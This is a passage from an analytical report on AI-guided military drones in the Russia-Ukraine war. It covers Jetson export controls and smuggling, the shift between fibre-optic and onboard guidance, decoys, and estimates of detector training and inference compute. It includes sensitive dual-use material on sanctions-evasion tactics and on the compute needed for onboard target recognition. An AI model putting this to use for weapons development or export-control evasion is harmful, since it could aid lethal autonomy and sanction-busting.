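The threshold would have to fall from 4,800 to 624 or less to cover the module in the S-71M, and to 264 to cover the Orin Nano 8GB. Microsoft requires the AI processor in Copilot+ laptops to deliver at least 40 TOPS, which gives a score of at least 320 at 8 bits, so a threshold low enough to cover the Nano would also cover all of those laptops.

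Nvidia doesn't appear to publish how many Jetsons it sells. If it sold a million a year, a figure assumed here only for scale, the V2U's 11,000 to 18,000 modules would be 1 to 2 percent of sales. Officials would then have to process 50 to 100 licences for schools, farms and factories for every module that might end up in a V2U. Registering the modules under a treaty would involve just as many of them. It would take less work to make distributors check who places large orders. Smugglers can avoid that check by buying in small lots, and TechSpot reports that they already relabel the goods as consumer gadgets and forward them in small parcels through shell companies.

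Even if a rule kept Jetsons out of Russian weapons, Russia could use other computers. It reportedly began using the Raspberry Pi 4, a British hobby board, in Geran drones in 2023, according to UNITED24 Media's *British Raspberry Pi Found Powering Russia's Geran Strike Drone Despite Sanctions*. The maker's revenue that year was about $266 million, equivalent to some 5 million boards at $50 each, so Russian purchases would be no easier to pick out than purchases of Jetsons. The Raspberry Pi 4 has no dedicated circuit for neural networks, but it can handle navigation and simple tracking.

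For recognition, a better substitute is the RK3588 from the Chinese company Rockchip, which comes on many small Chinese boards and has a neural unit rated at 6 trillion operations a second (TOPS). A network that needs 0.3 trillion operations a second would use 5 percent of that rating. Phone processors are often faster, and factories make them in enormous numbers, but they are hard to use outside a phone because manufacturers seldom give small customers the documentation and software.

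Replacing the Jetson would still take Russian developers some time. They would have to convert their networks to another company's software, test them again and perhaps use smaller ones. Ukrainian military intelligence estimates that Russia still can't fully replace foreign high-tech parts with its own, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile* (2026). The agency has an interest in saying so because it wants tighter sanctions, but it is probably right about Russian-made chips. However, a Chinese chip would also work, and Western governments have much less influence over who gets one.

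### What the controls cost Russia

The price Russia pays for a smuggled Jetson does not seem to be public. DroneXL gives a price of $1,500 to $2,000, which would be 2.5 to 3.3 times the list price of an Orin NX 16GB, but presents it as the ordinary price, not the price of a smuggled unit.

Russian customs figures showed imports of Intel processors falling by 95 percent in 2024, but the Russian computer maker Rikor said it bought more than 120,000 processors that year, about 30 percent more than in 2023. Comments by an industry executive quoted in TechSpot suggest that importers had often stopped declaring the goods as processors. For Rikor, at least, the sanctions seem to have affected how processors were declared more than how many it could buy.

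The best evidence for the controls involves chips much more expensive than the Jetson. In November 2026, the smuggling of H100 and H200 chips to Russia through China temporarily broke down, according to a Gamers Nexus investigation summarised by RBC-Ukraine. The Chinese middlemen ran short and tried to order from an independent American IT company, which refused for fear of prosecution. That threat works when a single order is large enough to look suspicious, so it is less likely to stop someone who wants 20 Jetsons.

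Yle's long list of one-time sellers also suggests higher costs for Russian buyers. They apparently have to keep finding new suppliers, each of which wants a margin and may lose a shipment. With so many one-time sellers, a blacklist often names a company that has already made its only sale.

The effect of a higher price depends on the weapon. If smuggling doubles the $599 list price of an Orin NX 16GB, each drone or missile costs $599 more. That is 1.2 percent of the price of a $50,000 Shahed and a negligible share of the price of a cruise missile. But even at list price, the module costs more than the rest of a $400 FPV drone. Russia reportedly plans to make 7 million FPV drones in 2026. Putting a module in a tenth of them would take 700,000 modules, worth about $420 million at list price. That is almost four times the value of all the Nvidia goods that Yle found in nearly five years of records,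 so Russia would need a cheaper chip for that many drones even without the markup.

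## How quickly each side adapts

Chips are only useful to an army if it can build them into drones that work against the enemy's current defences, which change several times a year. Since 2022, armies have responded to jamming first with stronger radios, then with automatic lock-on, then with control by cable, and have partly returned to onboard guidance.

### From radio to cable, and partly back

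In spring 2022 Ukrainian units used Mavics, Chinese camera quadcopters, to spot Russian columns 8 to 10 km away. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, describes what followed. Russia brought up truck-mounted jammers. Ukrainian crews added signal amplifiers, remote aerials and second batteries, which extended the drones' range to 10.5 km by autumn. FPV drones appeared in early 2023, and over that year jammers shrank from multi-ton trucks to devices of 1 to 30 kg, partly because large jammers give off strong signals that made them easy targets. A small jammer can also sit right beside whatever it protects.

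Russia tried automatic lock-on early. The Lancet-3 is a loitering munition made by the Russian company Zala and commonly estimated to cost $50,000. According to the Institute for the Study of War, it introduced machine vision on the Russian side of the front in mid to late 2023. Observers soon reported glitches in the lock-on mode, including a strike on a pile of debris in January 2024. Other footage showed Lancets hitting artillery and rocket launchers, but not pursuing camouflaged targets. By February 2024, Western experts were questioning how automatic the drone was.

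One failed attack is not enough to estimate a failure rate, and Russia kept the Lancet in service. A Lancet operator later said in an interview that he switches on a feature called "Ira" for the final approach. Bondar traces the name to IRRA, software that Zala sells with its civilian drones for inspecting energy infrastructure and spotting fires. Zala also credited a Lancet with hitting a fast Ukrainian sea drone, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage thought a person had steered the Lancet to the end. The evidence that the lock-on now works well therefore comes mainly from the manufacturer and an operator on the Russian side.

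In February 2024 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, said that Ukraine would soon have its own equivalent, and Ukrainian forces demonstrated drones with machine vision in March. A month is too short to develop such a system, so the work was surely under way already. That summer the head of a Ukrainian drone maker blamed weak guidance algorithms for the delay in getting such drones to the front, and the 58th Brigade began flying the TFL-1 only in March 2025.

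Both armies turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Ukraine had experimented with them since 2022 but struggled to make them in large numbers, and Russia mass-produced them first. The Institute for the Study of War dates their impact from mid-2024, while Kostiuk and colleagues date the increase in Russian production from November that year. Between those dates, Russia used them on a large scale in its Kursk region, which Ukrainian troops had entered that year. Samuel Bendett, a specialist on Russian drones, said in the CSIS panel discussion *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025) that the drones were largely responsible for driving the Ukrainians out. Ukraine was still trying to catch up in June 2025.

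Onboard guidance returned in 2025, this time in much larger numbers. Russia's Tyuvik went into serial production in May, and Ukraine received tens of thousands of guidance computers. *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* (Council on Foreign Relations, June 2026) listed greater autonomy among the innovations that had reversed recent Russian gains. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on December 2 with drones that have an autonomous guidance system, and dates the start of the system's development to 2023.

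Guidance has not replaced fibre-optic cable, though. Vivdych (2026) reported in September, in *20% to 70%*, that fibre-optic drones now make up 70 percent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. The National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, so its share may not be typical. But this growth came while guidance modules were getting better and cheaper, so brigades probably don't see fibre-optic drones as a stopgap.

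### Why a cable beat machine vision

A fibre-optic drone carries a spool of glass fibre that unwinds behind it. Commands and video travel through the fibre as pulses of light, so there is no radio signal to jam or detect.

Terminal guidance solves a smaller problem than a fiber-optic cable does, because the pilot still has to reach the area by radio, find the target in a poor picture and mark it before the link fails. With a cable, the pilot sees a clear picture until impact, even when the drone is behind a hill, and can change targets, call off the attack, or steer the drone along a trench or into a building. A cable also needs no training images or tracking software. At the CSIS discussion, Kateryna Bondar said that "AI is really hard" and called the cable a much simpler solution. Factories could fit spools in 2024, while programmers were still working on trackers that lost their targets.

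The main drawback of fibre-optic control is weight. A standard coated fibre a quarter of a millimetre thick weighs about 70 g per kilometre, so 20 km weigh 1.4 kg without the spool. The Skynode S with its heatsink weighs about as much as half a kilometre of fibre. Kostiuk and colleagues give the range of Russian fibre-optic drones as 10 to 25 km and mention a few reports of 50 and 65 km. Fifty kilometres of standard fibre would weigh 3.5 kg, the most the Lupynis-10 can carry even over a short distance. The longest ranges therefore require a thinner fibre, a bigger drone or a very small warhead.

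Carrying a spool of optical fibre makes a drone slower and harder to control. The fibre can snag or break, and each drone occupies a pilot until it hits. Defenders can't jam the fibre link, so they rely on shotguns, nets and other barriers.

Beyond a few tens of kilometres, onboard guidance is more practical than fibre-optic cable. Russia's Molniya-2 flies up to 80 km, which would take 5.6 kg of standard fibre. Bondar writes that its onboard guidance gives it resistance to jamming comparable to that of fibre, without reducing its range, explosive load or battery capacity. This is true only once the operator has marked a target.

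Guidance can also reduce the number of drones needed per target. Breaking Defense quotes a CSIS estimate that guided drones often need one or two attempts instead of eight or nine. But a fibre-optic cable should bring a similar reduction, since it removes the same cause of failure. Nobody seems to have published hit rates for guided and fibre-optic drones against the same kinds of target, which a brigade would need to choose between them.

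### Copies, encryption and decoys

Drones that crash or fail to explode give each side a steady supply of the other's technology. Defense.info's *Russian Learning from Ukrainian Drone Warfare* estimates that engineers can copy a hardware design within weeks. It adds that President Putin has openly endorsed reverse engineering and that Russian forces systematically search social media for information about Ukrainian tactics.

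A fibre-optic drone is easy to copy because nearly everything new about it is hardware. A guidance module is harder to copy because most of the developer's work is in the software, which both sides encrypt, while the board is often a commercial product. Russian engineers could learn from a captured module which chip and camera it uses, but not how the tracker avoids drifting off a target. Encryption also protects the trained model, and with it some of the value of the combat footage used in training. It can't keep the general methods secret, since object detectors such as YOLOv5, which the V2U uses, are freely available.

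That footage may be the hardest thing to copy. Ukraine pools its combat data to see which units are effective and to train models, and Russia is trying to do the same, according to The Strategist. Bendett told the publication that three years of war had produced centuries' worth of data. This is plausible, since 3 million FPV flights of 15 minutes each would produce about 86 years of video if all of it were saved.

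Kryzhanivska reports that Russia recently sent dozens of jet-powered drones against Ukraine by day, although they are more effective at night. Analysts suspect that the purpose was to collect data for training and calibrating autonomous systems. Daylight would suit ordinary cameras, but a drone that explodes has to transmit its pictures first, so this explanation requires the drones to have had a working video link.

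Decoys become more useful as drones rely more on software to choose targets. When a pilot marks the target, a dummy tank has to fool a person, and perhaps also a reconnaissance crew that has watched it for hours without seeing it move. Against a self-targeting drone, it only has to fool the software for a few seconds. Developers can add pictures of dummies to the training data, but they first need to know which ones fooled their drones, and a drone without a radio can't send that information back.

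Software that recognises decoys should become more valuable if jamming becomes less effective, as a spokesman for The Fourth Law suggested to LB.ua in October 2026. His company sells guidance that would make jamming less effective, so he isn't neutral. Neither side appears to publish how many guided drones hit decoys.

### What the cycle times measure

People often say that this war changes every few weeks. Whether that is true depends on what is changing.

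According to Open Forum's *Brains v brutality*, a new battlefield technology in Ukraine lasted about seven months in service in 2022 before something replaced it. That period fell to five or six months in 2023, three or four in 2024, and four to six weeks by early 2025. These figures can't describe whole classes of equipment, since FPV drones have been in use for years and the TFL-1 has been at the front since March 2025. They fit radio frequencies, aerials and individual versions of a product better.

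At a Kyiv forum in September 2026, Maria Berlinska, who heads the drone training project Victory Drones, said that frontline technology can change within several months. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* reports that she wanted engineers to forecast Russian developments six to twelve months ahead. Berlinska was probably referring to larger changes, though the pace may instead have slowed since early 2025.

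A radio can take longer to develop than it stays useful. If development takes three months and the radio is useful for five weeks, its maker needs about three versions in development at any time to avoid gaps.

CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes how Russia develops the Geran, its version of the long-range Shahed drone. Russia tests improvised changes in combat, then standardises what works and drops the rest. *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026) shows how long the defenders took to respond to a new jet-powered type. In early summer 2026, nearly half of these drones got through. A few months later, Ukraine's General Staff reported an interception rate of 77.4 percent, so the share getting through had roughly halved.

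| What the figure measures | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, choosing and ordering a system in Ukraine | about a week | CSIS |
| Copying a hardware design | weeks | Defense.info |
| Changing the Geran in response to combat | weeks | CSIS |
| Developing and testing a new unmanned system | weeks to several months | CSIS |
| Improving Ukraine's defence against a new jet drone | a few months | Muchitsch |
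| Certifying a mobile drone repair workshop in Ukraine | nine months | Open Forum |
| Taking the Tyuvik from first showing to serial production | 11 months | Institute for the Study of War |

The week in the first row is a best case, and it ends with a signed contract, not delivery. The inventors of the repair workshop waited nine months for a certificate, even though they had written the certification criteria themselves.

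Adding guidance to an existing drone takes an intermediate amount of time. Fitting ZIR's recognition module to a new type of drone reportedly takes a few weeks to a month because, as Kostiuk and colleagues note, developers have to tune such modules to each airframe.

The Tyuvik's 11 months look typical for a completely new type of drone. The Molniya first appeared in combat in May 2024, and 16 months later Russia was launching 2,200 Molniya-2s a month. So an army can change a drone's parts within weeks but still need a year or more to field a new design in large numbers.

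There seems to be no public information on how long a software update or a retrained model takes to reach the front. When a new kind of camouflage appears, developers have to obtain and label pictures of it, retrain and test the network, and load it onto drones that may already be with the troops. Bondar describes a Russian product, Mushtra-E, that automates much of this process at an airbase or with a unit in the field. Its maker, the Kronshtadt Group, has a poor record of turning announcements into working weapons, so the product's existence is not evidence that Russia retrains its models quickly.

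### Ukraine's firms and Russia's garages

Ukraine relies on competition among many small companies. The state agency Brave1 connects more than 2,000 start-ups and smaller firms with investors, grants and military buyers. Engineers hear directly from the units that fly their drones. Units earn points for confirmed hits, with more for certain targets such as enemy drone pilots, and can order equipment through an online platform that Open Forum compares to Amazon. A drone that keeps failing should therefore lose customers quickly.

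A drawback of the points is that they reward what already works. A unit testing an immature guidance module may miss targets it would have hit with a cable-guided drone. The state can partly offset this by awarding extra points for new equipment, as it planned to do for the Vyriy-10-TFL-1.

Having so many suppliers also slows Ukraine's adaptation. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* counts around 400 types of drone in Ukrainian service. At three weeks per type, a single team would need more than two years to fit its module to 40 of them. Ukraine set up its Unmanned Systems Forces partly to manage this variety, by developing common standards and passing on what units learn.

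Money also limits how quickly Ukraine can adapt. According to Kostiuk and colleagues, Ukraine's government can afford only about a third of what the country's arms industry could produce. The Institute for the Study of War also found fragmented AI projects and a shortage of computing power and specialists. In May 2025 Bondar warned at the CSIS discussion that Ukrainian developers had reached a "glass ceiling" with freely available AI and needed far more investment. Since then, the TFL-1's advertised lock range has doubled and Ukraine has tested a drone that selects its own targets, which suggests that the ceiling was higher than Bondar thought.

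Many of Russia's new designs come from volunteers and start-ups known as the "people's VPK", after the Russian abbreviation for the military-industrial complex. The best example is the Molniya, which engineers first built in garages, working closely with frontline soldiers. The state then paid for mass production. The first version reportedly cost about $300. Even at three times that price, the 2,200 Molniya-2s that Russia launched in September 2025 would have cost about $2 million, compared with $20 million for that month's 400 Lancets.

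Bondar writes that every mass-produced Molniya now has simple terminal guidance, without target recognition. At the September 2025 rate, that would mean more than 26,000 guided Molniya-2s a year, not far below the 33,000 guidance kits the Pentagon bought for Ukraine.

Russia has scaled up training in the same way. Project Archangel, a volunteer network founded in 2022, opened drone schools in about 20 cities. In August 2025 it began helping the arms maker Kalashnikov choose independent designs for mass production. The defence ministry set up Rubicon in August 2024, modelled it partly on Archangel and drew some of its staff from successful volunteer units. Rubicon's pilots both fight and teach, so a tactic that works in one sector can spread to others.

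### Does Russia centralise too much?

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War argued that Russia's centralised approach might hold back its AI drones. The Kremlin was bringing volunteer developers under state control, restricting their crowdfunding and keeping some of them away from the front. The institute also cited a state-backed drone centre at the base of the Sudoplatov volunteer battalion, which reportedly made cheap, ineffective drones that were vulnerable to jamming.

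Bondar's 2026 account supports part of this argument. Kronshtadt, which depends on state contracts, has promoted drone swarms since 2021, but none has been confirmed in combat. By August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. Civilian AI policy is also becoming more centralised. In February 2026 Putin created a presidential commission on AI that includes the defence minister and the head of the FSB security service.

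But for attack drones, Russia mostly centralises production rather than invention. The defence minister, Andrei Belousov, has publicly praised "garage-level development and assembly". The institute's own figures also suggest that the state spreads its money widely. It reportedly gave 243 billion rubles to 407 aircraft companies in 2023 and 2024, an average of about $7 million each. Even Sudoplatov appears to have had some success, as Bondar reports that a company of that name oversees production of the Molniya, one of Russia's most successful drones. If the company grew out of the same battalion, it was given that role after starting out with poor drones.

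Bondar's case studies can't show how often this system works. The Molniya is one success among hundreds of garage projects, and officials may have overlooked better designs. The V2U is not conclusive evidence either, because nobody outside Russia seems to know for certain who makes it. CSIS considers Russia the closest to full onboard autonomy, but attributes this partly to Russia having fewer ethical and legal limits than the West, a reason unrelated to how well it organises innovation.

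The institute's prediction therefore looks too pessimistic about Russia so far. Russia was first to use fibre-optic drones on a large scale, and it has since put simple guidance on a mass-produced drone. Kostiuk and colleagues also judge that Russia scales up production faster, though Ukraine was testing fibre-optic drones two years before Russia used them in large numbers. The restrictions on volunteers could still hurt Russia, because the state can only scale up good designs if engineers and soldiers keep developing them.

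## How much computing the drones need

Each new kind of camouflage or decoy gives developers a reason to retrain their recognition models, and how often they can do so depends partly on how much computing it takes. No drone maker appears to publish that figure, but it can be estimated from public detectors because much of the software on the drones comes from them. The V2U runs YOLOv5, and CSIS reports that Ukrainian engineers increasingly build on open-source vision models to save time and money. Such an estimate is for a civilian detector, and the software on a particular drone may need many times more or less computing.

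### From one image to a trained model

Training compute depends on the size of the network, the number of images and how often the network sees each of them:

C = 3 × F × N × E

where C is the training compute in FLOP, F the FLOP the network needs to process one image, N the number of images and E the number of passes. In one pass, the network sees every image in the collection once.

The factor of 3 comes from the way networks learn. The computer runs an image through the network, compares the answer with the label, and then works backwards through the layers. For each layer it calculates how to change that layer's numbers and how much the previous layer contributed to the error. Each of these two calculations takes about as much work as the forward run, so the whole process takes about three times as much. *Backward forward FLOP ratio*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress,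 finds that the backward part alone can take three times as much work as the forward part in networks that have no heavy convolutional layers and process few images at a time. Detectors consist largely of heavy convolutional layers, so 3 is the right factor for them.

Ultralytics, the company that publishes the YOLO detectors, lists 8.7 billion FLOP per image for the smallest version of its 2023 model, YOLOv8, and 257.8 billion for the largest. The usual training collection, COCO, has about 118,000 photographs of everyday scenes. With 500 passes, the small detector needs

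3 × 8.7 × 10⁹ × 118,000 × 500 ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

or 1.5 million trillion operations. The large one needs about 4.6 × 10¹⁹. A single graphics card that achieves 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per second would finish the small detector in 21 hours and the large one in 26 days.

A drone developer can usually start from an existing network. One trained to find cars and people in photographs already responds to edges, wheels and outlines, so it can learn to find tanks from far fewer pictures than an untrained network would need. Retraining the small detector with 100 passes over 20,000 images takes about 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or 44 minutes on the same card.

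That card speed is a cautious assumption. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to how it calculates training compute, gives a peak of 125 trillion FLOP per second for Nvidia's V100, a data-centre chip already in use by 2020. In *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommend assuming 40 percent of a chip's peak for models other than language models. At that rate, a V100 would finish the retraining in 17 minutes. Training a small detector may reach less than 40 percent of peak, because the computer may not always load and prepare pictures fast enough to keep the chip busy.

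Collecting and labelling the pictures takes much longer than the computing, which a faster graphics card would shorten by less than an hour. Labelling 20,000 images at 10 seconds each takes 56 hours. According to CSIS, the team behind Zvook, the Ukrainian network of microphones, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type of drone and can then update all its stations remotely. An army that is slow to respond to new camouflage is therefore probably short of pictures or people, or has trouble getting the new model onto its drones.

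### How far the estimate could be off

Newer detectors need less computing per image. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives 5.4 billion FLOP for the smallest version of the company's current model and 193.9 billion for the largest, which is 38 and 25 percent less than for the smallest and largest versions of YOLOv8. The Ultralytics documentation has almost the same figures. The training results also support the assumption of 500 passes. When the developers trained YOLO26 on COCO from scratch, a new method reached slightly higher accuracy after 500 passes than the older method did after 600.

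The versions that Ultralytics released were trained for longer, though. They first made 150 passes through a larger collection, which Shao, Li and colleagues' *Objects365* (2019) describes as having more than 600,000 training images, with over 10 million objects marked by hand. The smallest version then made 245 passes through COCO and the largest made 40. The two stages together come to about 1.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for the smallest and 5.5 × 10¹⁹ for the largest, roughly a quarter more than the YOLOv8 estimates. Ultralytics says elsewhere that Objects365 has around 2 million images. That figure seems to describe a later release, but if the developers had used all 2 million, the smallest model's total would rise to 5.3 × 10¹⁸.

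All these totals are probably somewhat low. YOLO26 trains with two sets of output layers and then discards one, and Ultralytics lists the FLOP for the trimmed network. The totals also cover only the final training run. Jocher and colleagues chose some of their settings by evolutionary search, which trains models with randomly varied settings and keeps the best ones. They don't say how many models they trained this way. A hundred trials, each as long as the smallest model's COCO stage, would take 4.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 24 times the final run. The search raised the second-smallest model's accuracy score only from 47.4 to 47.8, so a developer short of time could skip it.

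The other inputs matter more, as the following variations on the first estimate show:

| Change to the small detector's training | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 passes instead of 500 | 3.1 × 10¹⁷ | 0.2 times |
| Smallest YOLO26 instead of smallest YOLOv8 | 9.6 × 10¹⁷ | 0.6 times |
| Images 1,280 pixels wide and high instead of 640 | 6.2 × 10¹⁸ | 4 times |
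| Largest YOLOv8 | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ | 30 times |
| 5 million images, as many as Avengers has | 6.5 × 10¹⁹ | 42 times |
| The last three changes together | 7.7 × 10²¹ | 5,000 times |

The last row is a generous upper limit for a single training run. It describes a network too big for most drones, trained for 500 passes through a collection that includes many similar frames. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, is rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second, according to *Compute FLOPs*, an online reference page. At 40 percent of that speed, 24 A100s would finish the run in a month, so a well-funded company could afford it.

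Epoch AI gives its estimates an error range. The true value should lie within a factor of 3 of the estimate if the developer reports all the details, and within a factor of 31 if the estimate relies almost entirely on plausible ranges for unreported details. The factor of 31 applies to drone software, because nobody outside the companies knows the network, the number of training images or the number of passes through them. Applied to 1.5 × 10¹⁸, it gives a range from 5 × 10¹⁶ to 4.8 × 10¹⁹, which happens to run from the short retraining job to the large detector.

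### Thirty images a second

In flight, the drone only runs the network forwards, so the factor of 3 disappears. At 30 images a second, the smallest YOLOv8 needs 30 × 8.7 billion, or 0.26 trillion operations per second. The next table compares several detectors with the rated speed of the Skynode S and with Nvidia's dense ratings for two of the Jetson modules:

| Detector | Operations per second | Share of Skynode S (2.3 TOPS) | Share of Orin Nano 8GB (33 TOPS) | Share of Orin NX 16GB (78 TOPS) |
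|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26, smallest | 0.16 trillion | 7% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| YOLOv8, smallest | 0.26 trillion | 11% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| YOLO26, medium | 2.0 trillion | 89% | 6% | 3% |
| YOLO26, largest | 5.8 trillion | 253% | 18% | 7% |
| YOLOv8, largest | 7.7 trillion | 336% | 23% | 10% |

These percentages make the boards look more capable than they are. Ultralytics' *Quick Start Guide* for the Jetson reports YOLO26's running times on an AGX Orin 64GB, which is rated at 138 dense TOPS. With 8-bit numbers, the smallest version took 2.30 milliseconds per image and the largest 9.33. Dividing each version's operations per image by its time gives 2.3 trillion operations per second for the smallest and 20.8 trillion for the largest, or 1.7 and 15 percent of the rating. The largest version does 36 times as much arithmetic as the smallest but takes only four times as long.

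The rating applies only when all the chip's arithmetic circuits are busy all the time. A small network can't keep them all busy. Each of its layers is a small job that the chip has to divide among more than 2,000 cores, and starting each job takes time no matter how small it is.

Memory speed is another limit. The AGX Orin can read about 205 billion bytes per second, so to reach 138 trillion operations per second it must do about 670 operations on every byte it reads. A data centre can get closer to that by reading part of the network once and applying it to a hundred images. A drone has to process each image as it arrives, because waiting for a hundred would take more than three seconds.

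Shorter numbers can lose their speed advantage when a model processes one image at a time. In that setting, the small YOLO26 ran more slowly with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones on the DGX Spark, another Nvidia computer, according to Ultralytics' *Quick Start Guide* for the machine. Shorter numbers also reduce accuracy somewhat. On the AGX Orin, the largest YOLO26 scored 0.659 with 32-bit numbers and 0.608 with 8-bit ones on a small set of test pictures. A buyer who compares boards by their 8-bit ratings is therefore comparing speeds in a format that a developer may not want to use.

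The software that runs the network can matter more than any of this. On the same AGX Orin, the largest YOLO26 took 6.5 seconds per image in the slowest format Ultralytics tested, about 700 times as long as in the fastest. The slow format probably ran on the ordinary processor instead of the graphics chip.

Ratings also don't reliably predict which of two boards will be faster. *YOLO26 at ~5 W*, a test on a developer's personal website, compared a Jetson Orin Nano 8GB, rated at 33 TOPS, with the Hailo-8, an AI chip rated at 26 TOPS. Both drew about 5 watts. The Hailo was faster on the three smaller networks, while the Jetson was more accurate at every size. The Jetson was running in a low-power mode, and it can reach 33 TOPS only at full power. A drone designer who wants to save battery or avoid a heavy heatsink has to give up computing speed in the same way.

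Even so, most of the boards found in drones are fast enough for a small detector. At 30 images a second, the computer has 33 milliseconds per image. The AGX Orin needs 2.3, plus some time to prepare the image and read out the boxes. The Skynode S has a much smaller margin. If it achieved 10 percent of its rating, it would process 26 images a second with the smallest YOLOv8 and 43 with the smallest YOLO26. At 1.7 percent it would process fewer than 10 with either, though a chip with fewer circuits should be easier to use fully. A slow detector can still be useful, because a simple tracker can follow the object between detections.

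Better software reduces the need for a special chip. Ultralytics' *YOLO26 vs YOLOv8* reports that the smallest version of YOLO26 takes 38.9 milliseconds per image, or almost 26 images a second, on an Intel Xeon processor without any AI hardware. The smallest YOLOv8 takes 80.4 milliseconds and is less accurate, scoring 37.3 compared with 40.9. The Xeon is a server processor and much faster than a drone's, but if each generation halves the work, a board that is too slow today may be fast enough in a few years.

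### Computing that others have already done

Retraining a detector for a drone can take much less computing than its original developer used to train it. A recent example is YOLO26, for which Ultralytics published enough of the training recipe to estimate the computing. Pretraining the smallest network on Objects365 took about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and anyone can download the result. Retraining the finished model on 20,000 images adds 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, so Ultralytics would have done 98 percent of the computing behind the drone's detector.

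Some detectors are built on networks that took far more computing to train. Jocher and colleagues note that many of their transformer-based competitors rely on large pretrained vision networks. Epoch AI estimates that ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained in 2020, took 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is 5,000 times as much as the small detector took and slightly more than the extreme case in the table of variations. Nobody is known to have built a drone's detector on ImageGPT, but the figure gives an idea of how much computing such networks can take.

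How much of this training compute to count toward a drone's total is debatable. Ultralytics trained its network once for thousands of users, most of whom have nothing to do with weapons. If all of the training counted toward each drone, a student's wildlife camera using the same network would appear to need just as much computing. Leaving the training out understates the computing a developer would need without access to public models, but almost no developer is in that position because the files are free and easy to copy.

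A bigger model can also help by labelling training pictures automatically. CSIS reports that the Avengers team developed AI models to help its analysts annotate footage. Jocher and colleagues used automatic labelling to train a version of YOLO26 that finds objects from a written description. People had missed many objects in the training pictures, so the team used an earlier detector, which could recognise 4,585 classes, to add those it detected with reasonable confidence. This raised the accuracy score by 1.1 to 1.3 points.

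Labelling with a detector takes little computing, because the network processes each picture only once and isn't trained on it. The largest YOLO26 could label 5 million frames for about 1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than it takes to train the small detector. A large model that handles both pictures and text needs much more. It does about two operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each small unit of text or image. With 70 billion parameters and 1,000 units per picture, it would need 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per picture, or 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to label 20,000 pictures. That is over 50 times as much as retraining the small detector on those pictures.

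The large model also had to be trained. *Compute FLOPs* gives 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP for training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, about 200,000 times as much as for the small detector. If drone developers label their pictures with a large model, most of the hidden computing would be in that model's training, but there is no public evidence of how many do. A developer could also pay people to label the pictures. At 10 seconds each, 20,000 pictures would take one person seven or eight working days, so the large model saves time but isn't essential.

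Simulation can replace some of the pictures, as it may have done for the Molniya's software. The computing required depends on how realistic the pictures have to be. A graphics card that draws 10 images a second, as a video game might, makes a million in 28 hours. If each image takes 10 seconds, a million take 116 days, or a little over a day on 100 cards. At 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, a million images take about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP at the faster speed and 2 × 10²⁰ at the slower one. These speeds are assumptions, since neither army has described its simulators in enough detail for a better estimate.

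The largest continuing demand probably comes from servers that analyse video. Ukraine's defence ministry runs 100,000 drone streams a month through its Avengers software. If the streams last half an hour on average and the software analyses all 30 frames a second, it processes 5.4 billion frames a month. Running the largest YOLOv8 model on all of them would take 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP a month, or 30 times as much as training it. Four or five A100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed could handle the average load, though the ministry would need more for busy hours.

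Another estimate of the demand starts from CSIS's report that Ukraine's battle-management system receives tens of terabytes of data a day, including photographs, sound and text. If 30 terabytes of that were video, at 1.8 gigabytes an hour, there would be almost 17,000 hours of it a day, and processing it would take about 43 A100s. Frames with 2 million pixels instead of 640 by 640 would take five times as many. The ministry might therefore need anything from a handful of chips to a few hundred.

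The ministry was already rationing its automatic analysis in early 2025. A few hundred data-centre chips are a small order for a technology company but a significant expense for a ministry that also has to buy shells. Some of the analysis improves the drones indirectly, because analysts' corrections can become new training data. Most of it helps commanders find targets and would continue even if no drone carried a detector.

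### A million modules on paper

The chips on the drones add up to a large number if there are enough of them. The dense 8-bit ratings are 33 TOPS for the Orin Nano 8GB and about 2,000 TOPS for an H100, so a million Orin Nanos are equal to

1,000,000 × 33 / 2,000 = 16,500 H100s

Nvidia rates the Orin Nano at 17 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, which are more suitable for training. Using that figure in the comparison gives nearly the same answer. A million of the faster Orin NX 16GB would equal 39,000.

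No such fleet exists, and most of Ukraine's guided drones probably carry much slower chips than a Jetson. A million boards with the Skynode's rating would have the computing power of only 1,150 H100s. If 1,000 of the servers that an Indian company shipped to Russia in 2024 held eight H100s each, they would have the computing power of 485,000 Jetson Orin Nanos.

The sum is also a poor measure of what the modules could do together. A million Orin Nanos spread over a front line could not repeat GPT-3's training, whereas 16,500 H100s in a data centre could do it in about 13 hours at 40 percent of their rated speed.

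Memory is the first obstacle. The Orin Nano has 8 gigabytes, while *Computational Foundations*, a set of lecture notes, states that the largest language models have over a trillion parameters and require terabytes. At two bytes each, a trillion parameters fill 2 terabytes, or the memory of 250 modules. Training typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer also has to store how it is changing each one. One copy of the model would therefore be spread across 2,000 modules, which would have to exchange intermediate results at every step. An H100 in a data centre can exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second with its neighbours, while a good mobile connection carries about one megabyte per second.

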